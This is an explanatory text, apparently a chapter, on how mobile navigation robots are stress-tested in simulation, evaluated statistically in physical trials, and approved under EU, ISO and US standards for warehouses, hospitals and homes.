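### Searching for rare failures

Random testing is slow to find rare failures. If a robot fails once in 10,000 runs, an engineer needs about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A search program can find such failures sooner by choosing tests that are more likely to cause them.

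One approach is to have a program generate difficult surroundings. The program places obstacles, runs the simulated robot and measures how close it came to failing. It then makes small changes to the most dangerous layouts and tests the robot in those. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes a pilot that adapted a scenario generator called Surrealist to ANYmal, a four-legged industrial robot that had to reach a given position and heading. Surrealist had already found serious obstacle-avoidance failures in PX4, a widely used drone autopilot.

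These layouts may be dangerous but very unlikely. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely way to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and Saksena (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, and their co-authors demonstrated it on a system that prevents aircraft from colliding. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

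Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, and a is what the surroundings do next, such as a pedestrian's movement or an error in a sensor reading. E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The search program controls the surroundings, not the robot. It learns by trial and reward to find the most probable sequence of events that causes a failure. It needs no information about how the robot's software works, only the probability of each step and whether a failure occurred.

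Suppose a person walks past a hospital robot and the program chooses the person's movement at each of four steps. At each step, a small drift towards the robot has a probability of 0.3 and a lunge has a probability of 0.01. If one lunge and three drifts cause a collision, that sequence has a probability of 0.01 × 0.3³, or about 0.0003. If four drifts also cause a collision, that sequence has a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. The program should report the four drifts because they are 30 times as likely. Without that report, an engineer might prepare only for the lunge.

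Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that no other failure can be more likely than the most likely one. This limits the probability of each failure sequence, but not their total probability. If 50 other sequences each had a probability of 0.005, the robot would collide in more than a quarter of these encounters, even though the most likely sequence occurs in less than 1% of them. The search may also miss the most likely failure, in which case the limit is too low.

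A test on a simulated mobile robot shows why results from cases chosen for their difficulty don't give a failure rate. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) describes a robot that checks statistically whether it has enough sensor evidence to move safely. The researchers chose two difficult sensor settings by hand rather than by adaptive search. They ran 54 scenarios with each and kept these separate from their 324 ordinary scenarios.

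In the first setting, the sensor was very noisy but its errors were independent, so they tended to cancel out over repeated scans. The robot had no collisions but failed to finish 14 of its 54 trips. In the second, part of the error stayed the same from scan to scan, which broke an assumption behind the statistical check. The robot finished none of its trips. The check stopped it on 52 of them, and planning failed on the other two. A comparison robot that took a fixed number of scans finished 30 trips and collided in seven.

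The comparison robot had seven collisions in 54 trips (13%) with a sensor fault that the researchers chose. Its collision rate in service would depend partly on how often that fault occurred. The fault would cause collisions in about 0.013% of trips if it affected one trip in 1,000, and in 1.3% if it affected one in ten. The stress test cannot be used to estimate how often the fault occurs, and other faults would add to the total.

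The raw count of failures is even less informative when the search is adaptive, because the program keeps returning to situations in which the robot fails. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each failure by its probability, but they then need a realistic model of how often pedestrians drift, lunge or fail to notice the robot, because errors in that model also make the estimated failure rate wrong.

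Failures found in simulation are still useful because an engineer can fix the fault, rerun the same scenario to check the repair, and repeat the test after every software change. Lee and colleagues also describe a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. Engineers could use it to find what an update has broken before the robot returns to the ward.

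## Testing on physical robots: how many trials are enough

A physical trial exposes a navigation policy to real glass, momentum and network delays. But each run takes several minutes of someone's time, so researchers usually do dozens or hundreds instead of the thousands they could do in a simulator. With so few runs, the score depends heavily on chance and on what the team counts as a failure.

### One hundred routes in ten places

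In the July 2026 evaluation by Wang, Sheng and colleagues, described earlier, both the hybrid policy and the learned one fell short of their published scores in simulation:

| | Hybrid policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 66% | 61% |
| Success on the robot | 51% | 22% |
| Success with the right stopping place | 37% | 17% |
| Collisions on the robot | 7% | 51% |

The policies' success rates differed by 5 percentage points in simulation and by 29 on the robot. Some of the drop in success from simulation to the robot came from harder directions, because 30 of the 100 routes involved loosely worded requests or retracing a path. On the 70 routes with ordinary step-by-step directions, the hybrid succeeded 44 times (63%), close to its score in simulation. The learned policy succeeded on only 15 of those 70 (21%), so harder directions don't explain its drop.

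The team ended a run as soon as the robot hit something, so each collision counted as a failure. Collisions account for 51 of the learned policy's 78 failures and 7 of the hybrid's 49. Wang, Sheng and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the policy choosing a wrong direction or not detecting an obstacle. They partly blame the training data for the collisions. Simulated training routes usually take the shortest path for a robot of fixed size and pass close to obstacles, so a policy learns little about how much room to leave.

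The third row of the table uses a stricter definition of success. In 14 of the hybrid's 51 successes, the robot stopped within 3 m of its target but in the wrong place. For example, it stopped before going through a door when the directions were to go through and stop outside. The usual rule counts any stop within 3 m of the target as a success, so a hospital robot could stop in a fire door and still pass.

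The hybrid hit something in 7 of 20 runs in the two places with low stairs and in none of the 80 runs elsewhere. The overall collision rate of 7% is a poor forecast for any particular building, because the rate depends so much on whether the building has low stairs.

Newer models do better in simulation, but the physical evidence for them is thin. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let general-purpose models steer from a single camera view, and the best succeeded on 83% of 100 simulated routes. Optional waypoint and mapping tools raised the best result to 88%. The paper also describes 31 trials on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot but gives no success or collision rates for them. In some of these trials, the model turned too early and wedged the robot's rear in a doorway, because it had no information about how far the body extended behind the camera.

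### Four ways to count a failure

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-Navigator*, count a run as a failure if the safety operator presses the emergency stop or takes control to prevent a collision or fall. They repeat a run only if the logs confirm an equipment fault unrelated to navigation. This is a good rule, because a team that discarded every run with a takeover would remove the most dangerous ones from its results. But the success rate alone doesn't distinguish a run in which the robot nearly hit someone from one in which it stopped 2 m from its target, since both count as failures.

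*MEMVLN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate collision rate for a Unitree G1 humanoid, defined as the share of runs in which the robot touches something, including runs in which the contact blocks the robot or ends the run. A run in which the robot reaches its goal can therefore still count towards the collision rate.

*TANGO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the average number of collisions per run, also for a G1. The robot averaged 0.40 on routes of about 10 m and 1.07 on routes of about 30 m. The longer routes had more collisions per run but about the same number per metre. The average doesn't show how many runs involved a collision. The 0.40 comes from six collisions in 15 runs, which could have happened in six different runs or all in one.

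Suppose a robot makes ten runs. It reaches the goal without contact in five, and in two more after brushing against furniture, once in the first and four times in the second. It hits a wall and gets stuck in one run, and stops in the wrong place in another. In the last, the operator stops it just before it hits a person. The four teams' rules would give these results:

| Rule | Successes | Safety result |
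|---|---|---|
| A collision ends the run (Wang, Sheng and colleagues) | 5 of 10 | Collisions in 3 of 10 runs |
| A takeover is a failure (Feng, Chen and colleagues) | 7 of 10 | Included in the failures |
| Separate collision rate (Wang, Huang and colleagues) | 7 of 10 | Collisions in 3 of 10 runs |
| Collisions per run (Li, Chen and colleagues) | 7 of 10 | 0.6 per run |

The first row assumes that the robot would have reached its goal in two more of the runs if the team had let it continue. The collision figures all exclude the near miss with the person, which may be the most important event in the ten runs.

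Whether contact ends a run can also change which policy looks better. The MEMVLN policy succeeded in 12 of 30 runs on the humanoid, and in 14 of 30 after extra training. On one route, the retrained robot reached its goal in three of five runs and touched something in four of five, so at least two runs involved both. By the same reasoning, at least 2 of the original 12 successes and at least 4 of the later 14 across all routes included contact. If contact had ended the run, neither version could have succeeded more than 10 times, and the improvement might have disappeared.

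### Emergency stops and takeovers as data

Takeovers can also help engineers improve a policy. Wang, Huang and colleagues recorded 24 runs in which a person corrected the humanoid's mistakes, then used them for further training. They gave each corrected movement six times as much weight as one the person had accepted. The robot then succeeded in two more runs out of 30 than before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It touched something in 14 of 30 runs both before and after the training. The corrections may have taught it more about finding its goal than about avoiding contact.

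The number of takeovers depends on the operator as well as the robot. A cautious operator may stop a robot that would have braked by itself, and nobody can tell afterwards whether it would have. If this happened in 5 of 100 runs, it could lower the success rate by 5 percentage points. An operator who knows which policy is running might also be quicker to stop the one they trust less. Hiding which policy is running can reduce this bias. It also helps to record the robot's speed and distance from the obstacle at each takeover, so that others can judge how close it came to a collision.

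### Repeatable tests with standard obstacles

Laboratories can compare robots more easily if they use the same obstacles and layouts. Since 2014, the American standards body ASTM International has had a committee, F45, for tests of driverless industrial vehicles. The committee's work covers warehouses, factories and medical facilities, according to *A-Unmanned Ground Vehicles Research and Standard Test Methods*, a page from NIST, the US government's measurement institute.

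One F45 test, from ASTM (2021), checks whether a vehicle can get through a defined space with little clearance. It provides generic floor shapes to represent the places where such vehicles work. Another standard specifies reference objects, such as a pallet, to use as obstacles.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) covers objects that suddenly appear in a vehicle's path, within the range of its safety sensors. It measures how much kinetic energy the vehicle loses, which is more informative than recording only whether it hit the object. For example, if an object appears 1 m in front of a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, and the robot has a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.0 m/s², it loses about 49% of its kinetic energy before hitting the object. If a heavy load halves the braking, the robot still hits the object but loses only about 24% of its kinetic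 energy first.

Test results depend on the floor, the load and the robot's settings, so a guide from ASTM (2020) refers to companion standards for recording the surroundings, the vehicle's configuration and the obstacles.

ISO 18646 is an international series of performance tests for service robots. Its first part covers how wheeled robots move, including how they stop and cross door sills. The second covers navigation, including how well a robot detects and avoids obstacles.

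These tests make results repeatable by leaving out much of what happens on a ward. A mock ward or home reproduces some of this with beds, doors and people who follow a script. An actor can step out from behind a curtain whenever the robot crosses a line on the floor, so every robot faces the same encounter. If the encounter is too dangerous for an actor, the team can pull a dummy across the robot's path. The dummies should include children and people lying on the floor, since a robot that detects a standing adult may not detect either.

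The main objection to mock wards is that the actors know the robot is coming and may avoid it without meaning to. Using dummies makes the test stricter because they don't step aside, but dummies can't show whether a startled patient would fall. Engineers may also adjust the robot to suit the mock ward's layout, so they should change the layout between tests.

### What a clean record can rule out

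Suppose a robot completes 30 runs without touching anything. If each run has the same probability p of contact and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record, statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

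The true contact rate could therefore be as high as 9.5%. For larger numbers of runs, this 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The last column of the table shows what it would mean for a hospital robot that makes 50 trips a day:

| Runs without contact | Upper bound on contact rate | Contacts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13 a day |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 a day |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 every two days |
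| 300 | 1.0% | 1 every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 20 days |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a contact. At six minutes per run, as in the LoCoBot trials described earlier, this would take 300 hours. If there is one contact, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total. Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. For example, performance level d requires that a stop circuit have at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by trial would take about 3 million hours, or more than 340 years, without a failure.

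The calculation gives every contact equal weight. A hospital might accept a robot lightly brushing a wall once every 20 days, but not falling down a staircase that often. It can often reduce the risk of falls more cheaply by keeping the robot away from stairs than by running thousands of tests beside them.

### Is 60 out of 100 better than 53?

In Feng, Chen and colleagues' physical trials, their own system succeeded in 60 of 100 runs, DualVLN in 53 and StreamVLN in 49. One way to express the uncertainty is a Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives as:

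(p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

If a robot succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate is 50.2% to 69.1%. If it succeeds in 53 of 100, the interval is 43.3% to 62.5%.

The two intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't settle whether the systems differ. A direct test assumes that both have the same true success rate, for which the best estimate is 56.5%. The standard error of the difference is then:

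√(0.565 × 0.435 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.070

The observed difference of 0.07 is almost exactly one standard error. If the systems were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 32% of the time. Even the 11-point lead over StreamVLN could be due to chance, since two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time.

*Physical AI* calculates that a team needs about 356 independent runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one. The same calculation for 53% and 60% gives about 790. With fewer runs, a team can easily choose the wrong policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, describes an example with 20 runs of each policy and an 18-point difference in success, where the chance that the lower-scoring policy was actually better was still more than one in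 ten.

A team can sometimes save runs by stopping early. But if it checks the scores after every run and stops when one policy seems better, it will often choose a policy that was only lucky. A sequential test allows for these repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores, which hold more information than success or failure. In the survey of robot hands, one comparison needed 80 runs when they were scored as success or failure, but only 18 with a graded score.

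A navigation team could grade each run by the robot's smallest distance from a person or by its speed at contact. These measures would help the team compare how two robots usually behave, but they would give little information about a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, because the ordinary runs may show no sign of it.

### Repeated runs in one corridor

All these calculations assume that runs are independent, but physical trials seldom are. Ten runs down one corridor share the same floor, lighting and glass door. A robot that can't detect that door may hit it on every run, and ten successful runs provide little evidence that the robot would detect other doors.

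Results from Wang, Huang and colleagues cluster by route. They ran each of four policies five times on each of six routes, all in one place. On a route that ended at the second door on the right, all 20 attempts failed, and two of the policies touched something every time. The fifth attempt with those two policies on that route added almost nothing to the first four.

The 100 runs in the comparison between 60 and 53 successes were also 20 sets of directions, each repeated five times. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as:

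n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If ρ were 0.5, the 100 runs would count as only about 33, and the interval for a 60% success rate would widen to between 43% and 75%. Similarly, if 30 runs without contact consist of five identical repeats on each of six routes, they count as only six runs, and the upper bound on the contact rate rises from 9.5% to 39%.

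One trial can also change the conditions for the next. A robot that leaves a cart in the corridor may hit it on its next trip. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated industrial robots do a series of jobs without a reset, explains that treating such jobs as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. It recommends using the whole series as the unit for statistics, or accounting for the dependence between jobs. For a hospital, that unit might be a day of deliveries.

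It is better to spread 100 runs over many routes, times of day and loads. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) calculates intervals for conditions drawn independently from a stated distribution. A hospital could similarly list its delivery routes and choose test runs at random, in proportion to how often the robot will travel each route. It should then test the most dangerous places separately, because a random sample might include the top of a staircase only once.

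### Why a software update weakens old evidence

A robot's record of safe runs applies only to the software it was running at the time. Before its extra training, the MEMVLN humanoid touched something in one of five runs on one route and three of five on another. After the training, it did so in four of five runs on the first route and none of five on the second. The overall collision rate stayed at 46.7%. With so few runs, either change could be due to chance, but the results show how an unchanged overall rate could hide a new danger on one route.

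If an engineer updates the navigation policy after 3,000 clean runs, the new policy strictly has no runs of its own. The old runs still provide some evidence if the change is small, so the engineer might count them as 300 runs of the new policy. But the old data don't show whether 300 is right, because a small change in a neural network can greatly change the robot's behavior in a few situations.

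Some test results can remain valid after an update. Measurements of the brakes still apply if the robot's load, speed and brakes stay the same, and tests of a separate stop circuit still apply if the update doesn't change it. This is another advantage of keeping that circuit independent of the policy.

The robot's behaviour can also change without an update on the robot. The hybrid policy that Wang, Sheng and colleagues evaluated used a large model on a remote server. If a provider changed such a model, a hospital might not learn that its test results were out of date. An operator can reduce this risk by fixing the model's version in the contract and repeating a standard set of test runs after every change.

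### Staged deployment

Few teams can complete thousands of varied runs before a robot enters service, so some of the evidence has to come from service itself. In a staged deployment, the robot might first work in one corridor at night with an attendant, then by day, and later without the attendant. It moves to the next stage only after a set number of trips without a serious incident, and goes back a stage if one occurs.

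Wang, Sheng and colleagues describe trials like theirs as controlled deployment studies and warn against treating them as proof that a robot is ready for open shared spaces. They recommend deploying such systems only with reliable collision checks, an emergency stop, cautious speed limits and planning that takes people into account.

A testing stage can seem stricter than it is. Suppose a robot must complete 300 trips without contact before it may work unattended. A robot that touches something on 1% of trips has only about a 5% chance of passing, but one that does so on 0.2% of trips has about a 55% chance. At 50 trips a day, the second robot would then touch something about every ten days.

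Critics can also object that success in one stage is weak evidence of success in the next. Trials in an empty corridor at night don't test how the robot performs during visiting hours, and people may behave more carefully when an attendant is present. Each new stage also exposes patients to risk when they never agreed to take part in a test. These are good reasons to start each stage at low speed and to set the conditions for moving on before anyone has seen the results.

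### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, new software receives the robot's live sensor readings and calculates commands, but the old software or a person keeps driving. Engineers then look for moments when the new commands would have been dangerous. This adds almost no risk, and engineers can test the software in months of real traffic before letting it drive.

Shadow operation can't test the results of the new software's commands, because those commands don't move the robot. If the new software would have steered 2° further left, the robot would be 35 cm off the old route after 10 m, perhaps against a bed rail. The camera stays on the old route, so the software is never tested from that position. People also react to where the robot actually goes. Shadow operation can therefore show that the new software fails to detect a glass door, but it can't establish how often the software would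 collide when driving.

### Near-miss counts

Near misses are more common than contacts, so a team can measure their rate with fewer trips. Suppose a robot has a near miss on 5% of trips and one contact for every 100 near misses. In 3,000 trips, a hospital would expect about 150 near misses but only one or two contacts. If an update doubled both rates, the rise to about 300 near misses would be obvious, while a rise from one contact to three could easily be chance.

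The hospital needs a fixed definition for this to work, such as any emergency stop, or any approach within 0.5 m of a person at more than 0.5 m/s. As with collision rates, a looser definition raises the count even if the robot hasn't changed.

A stronger objection is that near misses may not predict contacts. An update could make the robot keep further from people it detects but more likely to fail to detect someone in dark clothing, so near misses would fall even as the danger rose. The robot's log would also omit near misses with people its sensors never detected. A hospital could estimate how many near misses the robot fails to record by checking the log against ceiling cameras or staff reports for a sample of trips.

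## Approval for warehouses, hospitals and homes

Most mobile robots in Europe and the United States can start work without government approval. The manufacturer assesses and reduces the risks, checks the results and declares that the robot meets the rules. The company that installs the robot and the organisation that uses it also have their own duties.

### From a list of hazards to a declaration

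The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out the usual steps. It applies from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer has to:

1. define the robot's intended use, along with any misuse that could result from "readily predictable human behaviour"
2. list the hazards and the situations in which people would be exposed to them
3. estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability
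4. decide which risks need reducing
5. reduce them and repeat the assessment, because a new safety measure can create a new hazard

The manufacturer must apply the measures in the fifth step in a fixed order. It must first try to design the hazard out, for example by making the robot lighter or slower. Next come devices such as scanners, which protect against any remaining hazard, and then instructions and training. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on a warning label if a lower speed would remove the hazard.

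The table applies these steps to a hospital delivery robot. The regulation doesn't prescribe a scoring scale, so the scores here are illustrative. Severity runs from 1 (a bruise) to 3 (a permanent or fatal injury). Likelihood runs from 1 (less than once in ten years) to 3 (once a month or more).

| Hazard | Severity × likelihood before | Design | Protective device | Instructions | Severity × likelihood after |
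|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel catches on the lift threshold and the loaded cart tips onto someone | 3 × 2 = 6 | Larger wheels, heavy boxes at the bottom | Sensor that keeps the robot out of a lift that isn't level | Maximum height for the load | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| The robot knocks or startles a patient with a walking frame, who falls | 3 × 3 = 9 | Lower speed | Scanner that stops the robot | No deliveries during walking practice | 3 × 2 = 6 |
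| The robot stops in a fire exit during an alarm | 3 × 2 = 6 | Parking bays away from doors | Alarm signal that sends the robot to the nearest bay | Staff practise pushing it clear | 3 × 1 = 3 |

None of the measures lowers the severity, because a frail patient can break a hip in any fall. The second risk also stays fairly high, since a patient can walk into a robot that has already stopped. The hospital could lower that risk further by sending the robot through a service corridor, a design change rather than another sensor.

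The measures also affect one another, which an engineer who assessed each row separately would miss. A longer protective field makes the robot stop sooner for patients, but also more often, sometimes in a doorway.

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a very unlikely death (3 × 1) the same score as a monthly bruise (1 × 3). These risks are not equally acceptable, so a hospital should consider severity separately before it accepts a total.

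The manufacturer then has to check that each measure works. For the lift, engineers could drive a fully loaded cart over the threshold with the lift floor at the worst height they expect. But 300 crossings without an accident would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, a robot that takes the lift on 50 trips a day, crossing a threshold at least 100 times, would average at least one failure a day. A calculation of how far the cart can tilt before it tips is therefore better evidence, and the crossings can confirm it. For the walking frame, the team needs to test whether the robot detects thin metal legs, since a depth camera in an earlier example missed a chrome pipe. For the exit, staff could set off the alarm while the robot is in a doorway, then repeat the test with its network connection cut.

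The manufacturer finally signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark to show that it takes responsibility for meeting European rules. It may carry out the whole assessment itself for most types of machine, but others require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

Devices that detect people fall in between. According to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, manufacturers may assess their own products in this category only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body. Harmonised standards are technical standards whose references the EU has published for this purpose.

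A hospital also legally becomes a manufacturer if it builds a robot for its own use, or if it modifies a purchased one in a way that the original manufacturer didn't plan and that makes new safety measures necessary. Suppose a hospital fits taller shelves to a robotic delivery cart, and the cart then needs extra weight at the bottom to keep it from tipping. The hospital would probably have to assess the modified robot and declare it safe, even though it changed no software.

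### Warehouses

The main international standard for warehouse robots is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. The edition from ISO (2023) lists automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots among its examples. According to its scope, the condition of the area where a truck operates significantly affects safety. An annex explains how to prepare that area.

ISO 3691-4 divides the site into zones. In a white paper on the 2020 edition, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that the older European standard had only restricted and hazard zones. ISO 3691-4 added confined zones and clearer requirements for each type, including for speed. The requirements also depend on whether the robot's personnel detection is active.

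This dependence matters because a robot sometimes has to drive very close to a rack to collect a pallet. A full-sized protective field would detect the rack and stop the robot. If an engineer shrinks the field or switches it off there, the site needs another protection, such as a much lower speed or a barrier that keeps people out. At 0.3 m/s, the robot in the earlier braking example would stop within about 14 cm, but something would still have to trigger the stop.

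The Machinery Regulation gives manufacturers a similar choice. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed area with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. If the risk assessment shows that one of these isn't enough, the machine needs both.

American warehouses can use the R15.08 series from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry body. Part 1 (A3, 2020) is for manufacturers, who should design robots to operate with acceptable risk in a "specified operating environment" and must document that environment. For example, a manufacturer might specify a dry, level floor and a load of up to 100 kg. A buyer whose site has a ramp would then know that the original assessment doesn't cover that site.

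Part 2 is mainly for integrators, the companies that install robots and adapt them to a site. According to A3, it sets requirements for integrating, configuring and customising a robot or a fleet. The Robot Report, a trade publication, says the manufacturer and the integrator should each give the user the information needed to operate the robots properly. The user is responsible for training and safe working practices, and A3 planned a third part on the user's duties.

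Under this arrangement, the work would typically divide as follows:

| | Manufacturer | Integrator | Warehouse operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting people | Fits the sensors and states what they detect | Sets the protective fields for the site | Keeps the sensors clean and tests them |
| Speed | States the braking performance | Sets a limit for each zone | Keeps loads within the limit |
| Zones | Documents the intended environment | Measures clearances and marks the zones | Keeps goods and untrained people out |
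| Commissioning | Supplies instructions and test methods | Tests the installed robots | Trains staff and reports changes |

One company can have several of these roles. A warehouse that draws its own protective fields also acts as the integrator, and the German insurers' study described earlier found that users often left out the manufacturer's safety margins.

Site commissioning is the set of checks the integrator makes before regular work begins. The integrator should measure the fully loaded robot's braking distance on the slipperiest part of the floor, lengthen the protective field if necessary, and measure the aisles. A robot 0.8 m wide in the middle of a 1.8 m aisle has 50 cm free on each side, but a pallet that sticks out by 20 cm leaves only 30 cm on that side, which could trap a person. The results are therefore valid only while the layout stays the same.

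R15.08 relies on trained people as well as layout. ANSI, the American standards institute, says Part 1 is for industrial environments where the people who interact with the robots have had safety training. The 2026 edition has the same technical content as the 2020 original, so the standard has not changed to reflect the newer learned policies.

### Hospitals

A robot that carries linen or meals is generally not a medical device, because nobody uses it to diagnose or treat patients. It must still meet general machinery rules, and the hospital must follow its usual fire and workplace rules. Choosing a technical standard is the harder problem.

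ISO states that ISO 3691-4 has no requirements for the additional hazards of trucks in public zones, and refers to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. A working draft of ISO 25874, a common standard for trucks and service robots, defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public has restricted access or none.

A hospital delivery robot works among trained logistics staff in the basement, much as it would in a warehouse, then takes a lift to a corridor full of visitors. If the manufacturer applied only the truck standard, its assessment might cover the basement but not the corridor. The safest approach is to assess the whole route for use around the public, including patients who can't move out of the way.

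HOSBOT's Utrecht pilot consisted of 15 runs in a logistics department. These runs are useful evidence for approving the robot there, but they don't show that it would be safe on a ward, where the people and the layout are different.

Two of those runs had server communication errors. Under the Machinery Regulation, an interrupted network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The hospital should test this directly, for example by disconnecting the network while the robot is waiting for a lift, while it is inside, and while it is leaving. The last test is the most important, because a robot that stops halfway through the lift door can block patients' beds as well as other robots.

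The trial should also check whether the lift stops level with the floor and whether the robot gives way to a bed that needs the same lift. If the doors begin to close on a cart, the lift has to reopen them, and the robot shouldn't push harder. After a shared ride, the robot needs to confirm which floor it is on before it sets off.

Robots need to be tested at fire doors in both ordinary operation and emergencies. In an exit doorway with a required width of 1.2 m, a cart 0.7 m wide would break California's limit of half the required width, even if it stopped for only a minute. The hospital can check this with a tape measure before running the robot. The hospital still has to test whether the robot clears the doorway during an alarm and whether one nurse can push it away if it doesn't.

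Infection control can affect navigation. Staff have to wipe the robot with the hospital's disinfectant, which may leave streaks on a camera or scanner window. The team should repeat the obstacle tests after cleaning, perhaps after as many wipes as the robot would get in a month. Wheels can also carry dirt from one ward to another, so an infection specialist may need to forbid some routes. The robot's map has to include these restrictions, and staff need a way to add new ones quickly during an outbreak.

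The new European rules also cover remote supervision. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must send a supervisor a complete and accurate picture of its movement and working area, and warn of dangerous situations. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run when the supervision function is inactive.

This may not require a person to watch every robot continuously. The robot could have an active connection and alert a supervisor only when it needs help, but the supervisor would then depend on the robot to recognise the danger. In the Tallinn bus crash, the robot's operator apparently could not detect that people had fallen inside the bus. A hospital should stage a few incidents during its trial, such as a dummy falling behind the robot, and check whether the supervisor receives a useful warning.

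### Homes

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for service robots. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The revision covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical applications. It sets requirements for physical contact with people and adds information on the reliability of safety functions.

ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 for formal approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026. The earlier draft, CEN and ISO's *prEN ISO 13482* (2024), contained no requirements for service robots in road traffic or for robots that carry people. Other rules would therefore need to cover a delivery robot when it crosses a street or a robotic wheelchair when it carries someone.

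In North America, manufacturers can also use UL 3300, a safety standard for robots that provide services, information, education or entertainment. It covers their electrical, fire and mechanical hazards. Like ISO 13482, it applies to the robot and can't be used to judge whether a particular home is suitable.

Rules for household appliances usually cover robot vacuums. The international safety standard for vacuum cleaners, IEC 60335-2-2, includes automatic battery-operated ones. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances insofar as the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment laws cover them, and the radio-equipment law normally covers a vacuum with Wi-Fi. Its manufacturer still has to make it safe, but doesn't have to apply the machinery rules on autonomous mobile machines.

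Legislators probably had washing machines and vacuums in mind when they drafted this exclusion. It makes sense for a small vacuum. One that weighs 4 kg and travels at 0.3 m/s has about 0.18 joules of kinetic energy, while HOSBOT's loaded cart has about 57 joules at 1.1 m/s, more than 300 times as much. The exclusion is harder to justify for a 40 kg humanoid that does housework. That robot would be much more dangerous than a vacuum, but if authorities classed it as a household appliance, it could fall outside rules written partly for autonomous robots.

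Homes get little site commissioning because no integrator visits. Nobody measures how far the robot slides on a polished floor, marks a staircase on its map or teaches visitors, such as grandchildren, how to behave around it. A manufacturer selling 100,000 robots can't inspect every home at a reasonable price, and an owner can rearrange the furniture the day after an inspection.

The manufacturer of a home robot has to design for the homes it expects, including difficult ones. In a warehouse, an integrator can put a barrier in front of the stairs, but a home robot has to detect the top step itself, even in bright sunlight or on a dark carpet. It also has to cope with users who haven't read the instructions. ISO's working draft of the common standard reflects this by describing service robots as usable with people of "any age or ability".

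A robot can do a small part of the commissioning itself. It might map the home at low speed, test its brakes on each type of floor and ask the owner to confirm where the stairs are. An owner may confirm a faulty map without looking closely, so the robot should be able to avoid a fall even if the owner's answer is wrong.

### Robots that must balance

A humanoid can fall when an emergency stop cuts its power, so the usual machine safety rules don't suit it well. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. It covers workplaces, so even when finished it would not by itself set the safety requirements for a humanoid in a home.

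The Machinery Regulation's general rules require a machine to be stable enough not to fall or move uncontrollably. If its shape doesn't provide enough stability, the manufacturer must include a way to anchor it. Anchoring works for a tall factory press but not for a robot that has to walk around.

The rules on emergency stops are more flexible. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and the stop device may trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. This could allow a humanoid to put down a raised foot or crouch before it loses power. But these rules don't apply to a mobile machine's travelling function, which has its own requirements for slowing and stopping. Without an agreed standard, a manufacturer has to show in its own risk assessment that its balancing software is reliable enough during the stop. The engineers who built the safety system described earlier around the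 Unitree G1 could not assign a failure rate to the robot's balancing software.

### European law from January 2027

TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from another German testing company, says that the old and new rules do not overlap. Machines that manufacturers place on the market by 19 January 2027 must meet the old directive, and those they place on the market after that date must meet the regulation. Shops may keep selling machines that were lawfully on the market before the change.

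This applies to each machine rather than each model. If a manufacturer supplies one robot to a hospital in December and an identical one in February, the two come under different laws, so the hospital can't assume that the paperwork for the first is enough for the second.

The regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the requirement covers only the learned safety system.

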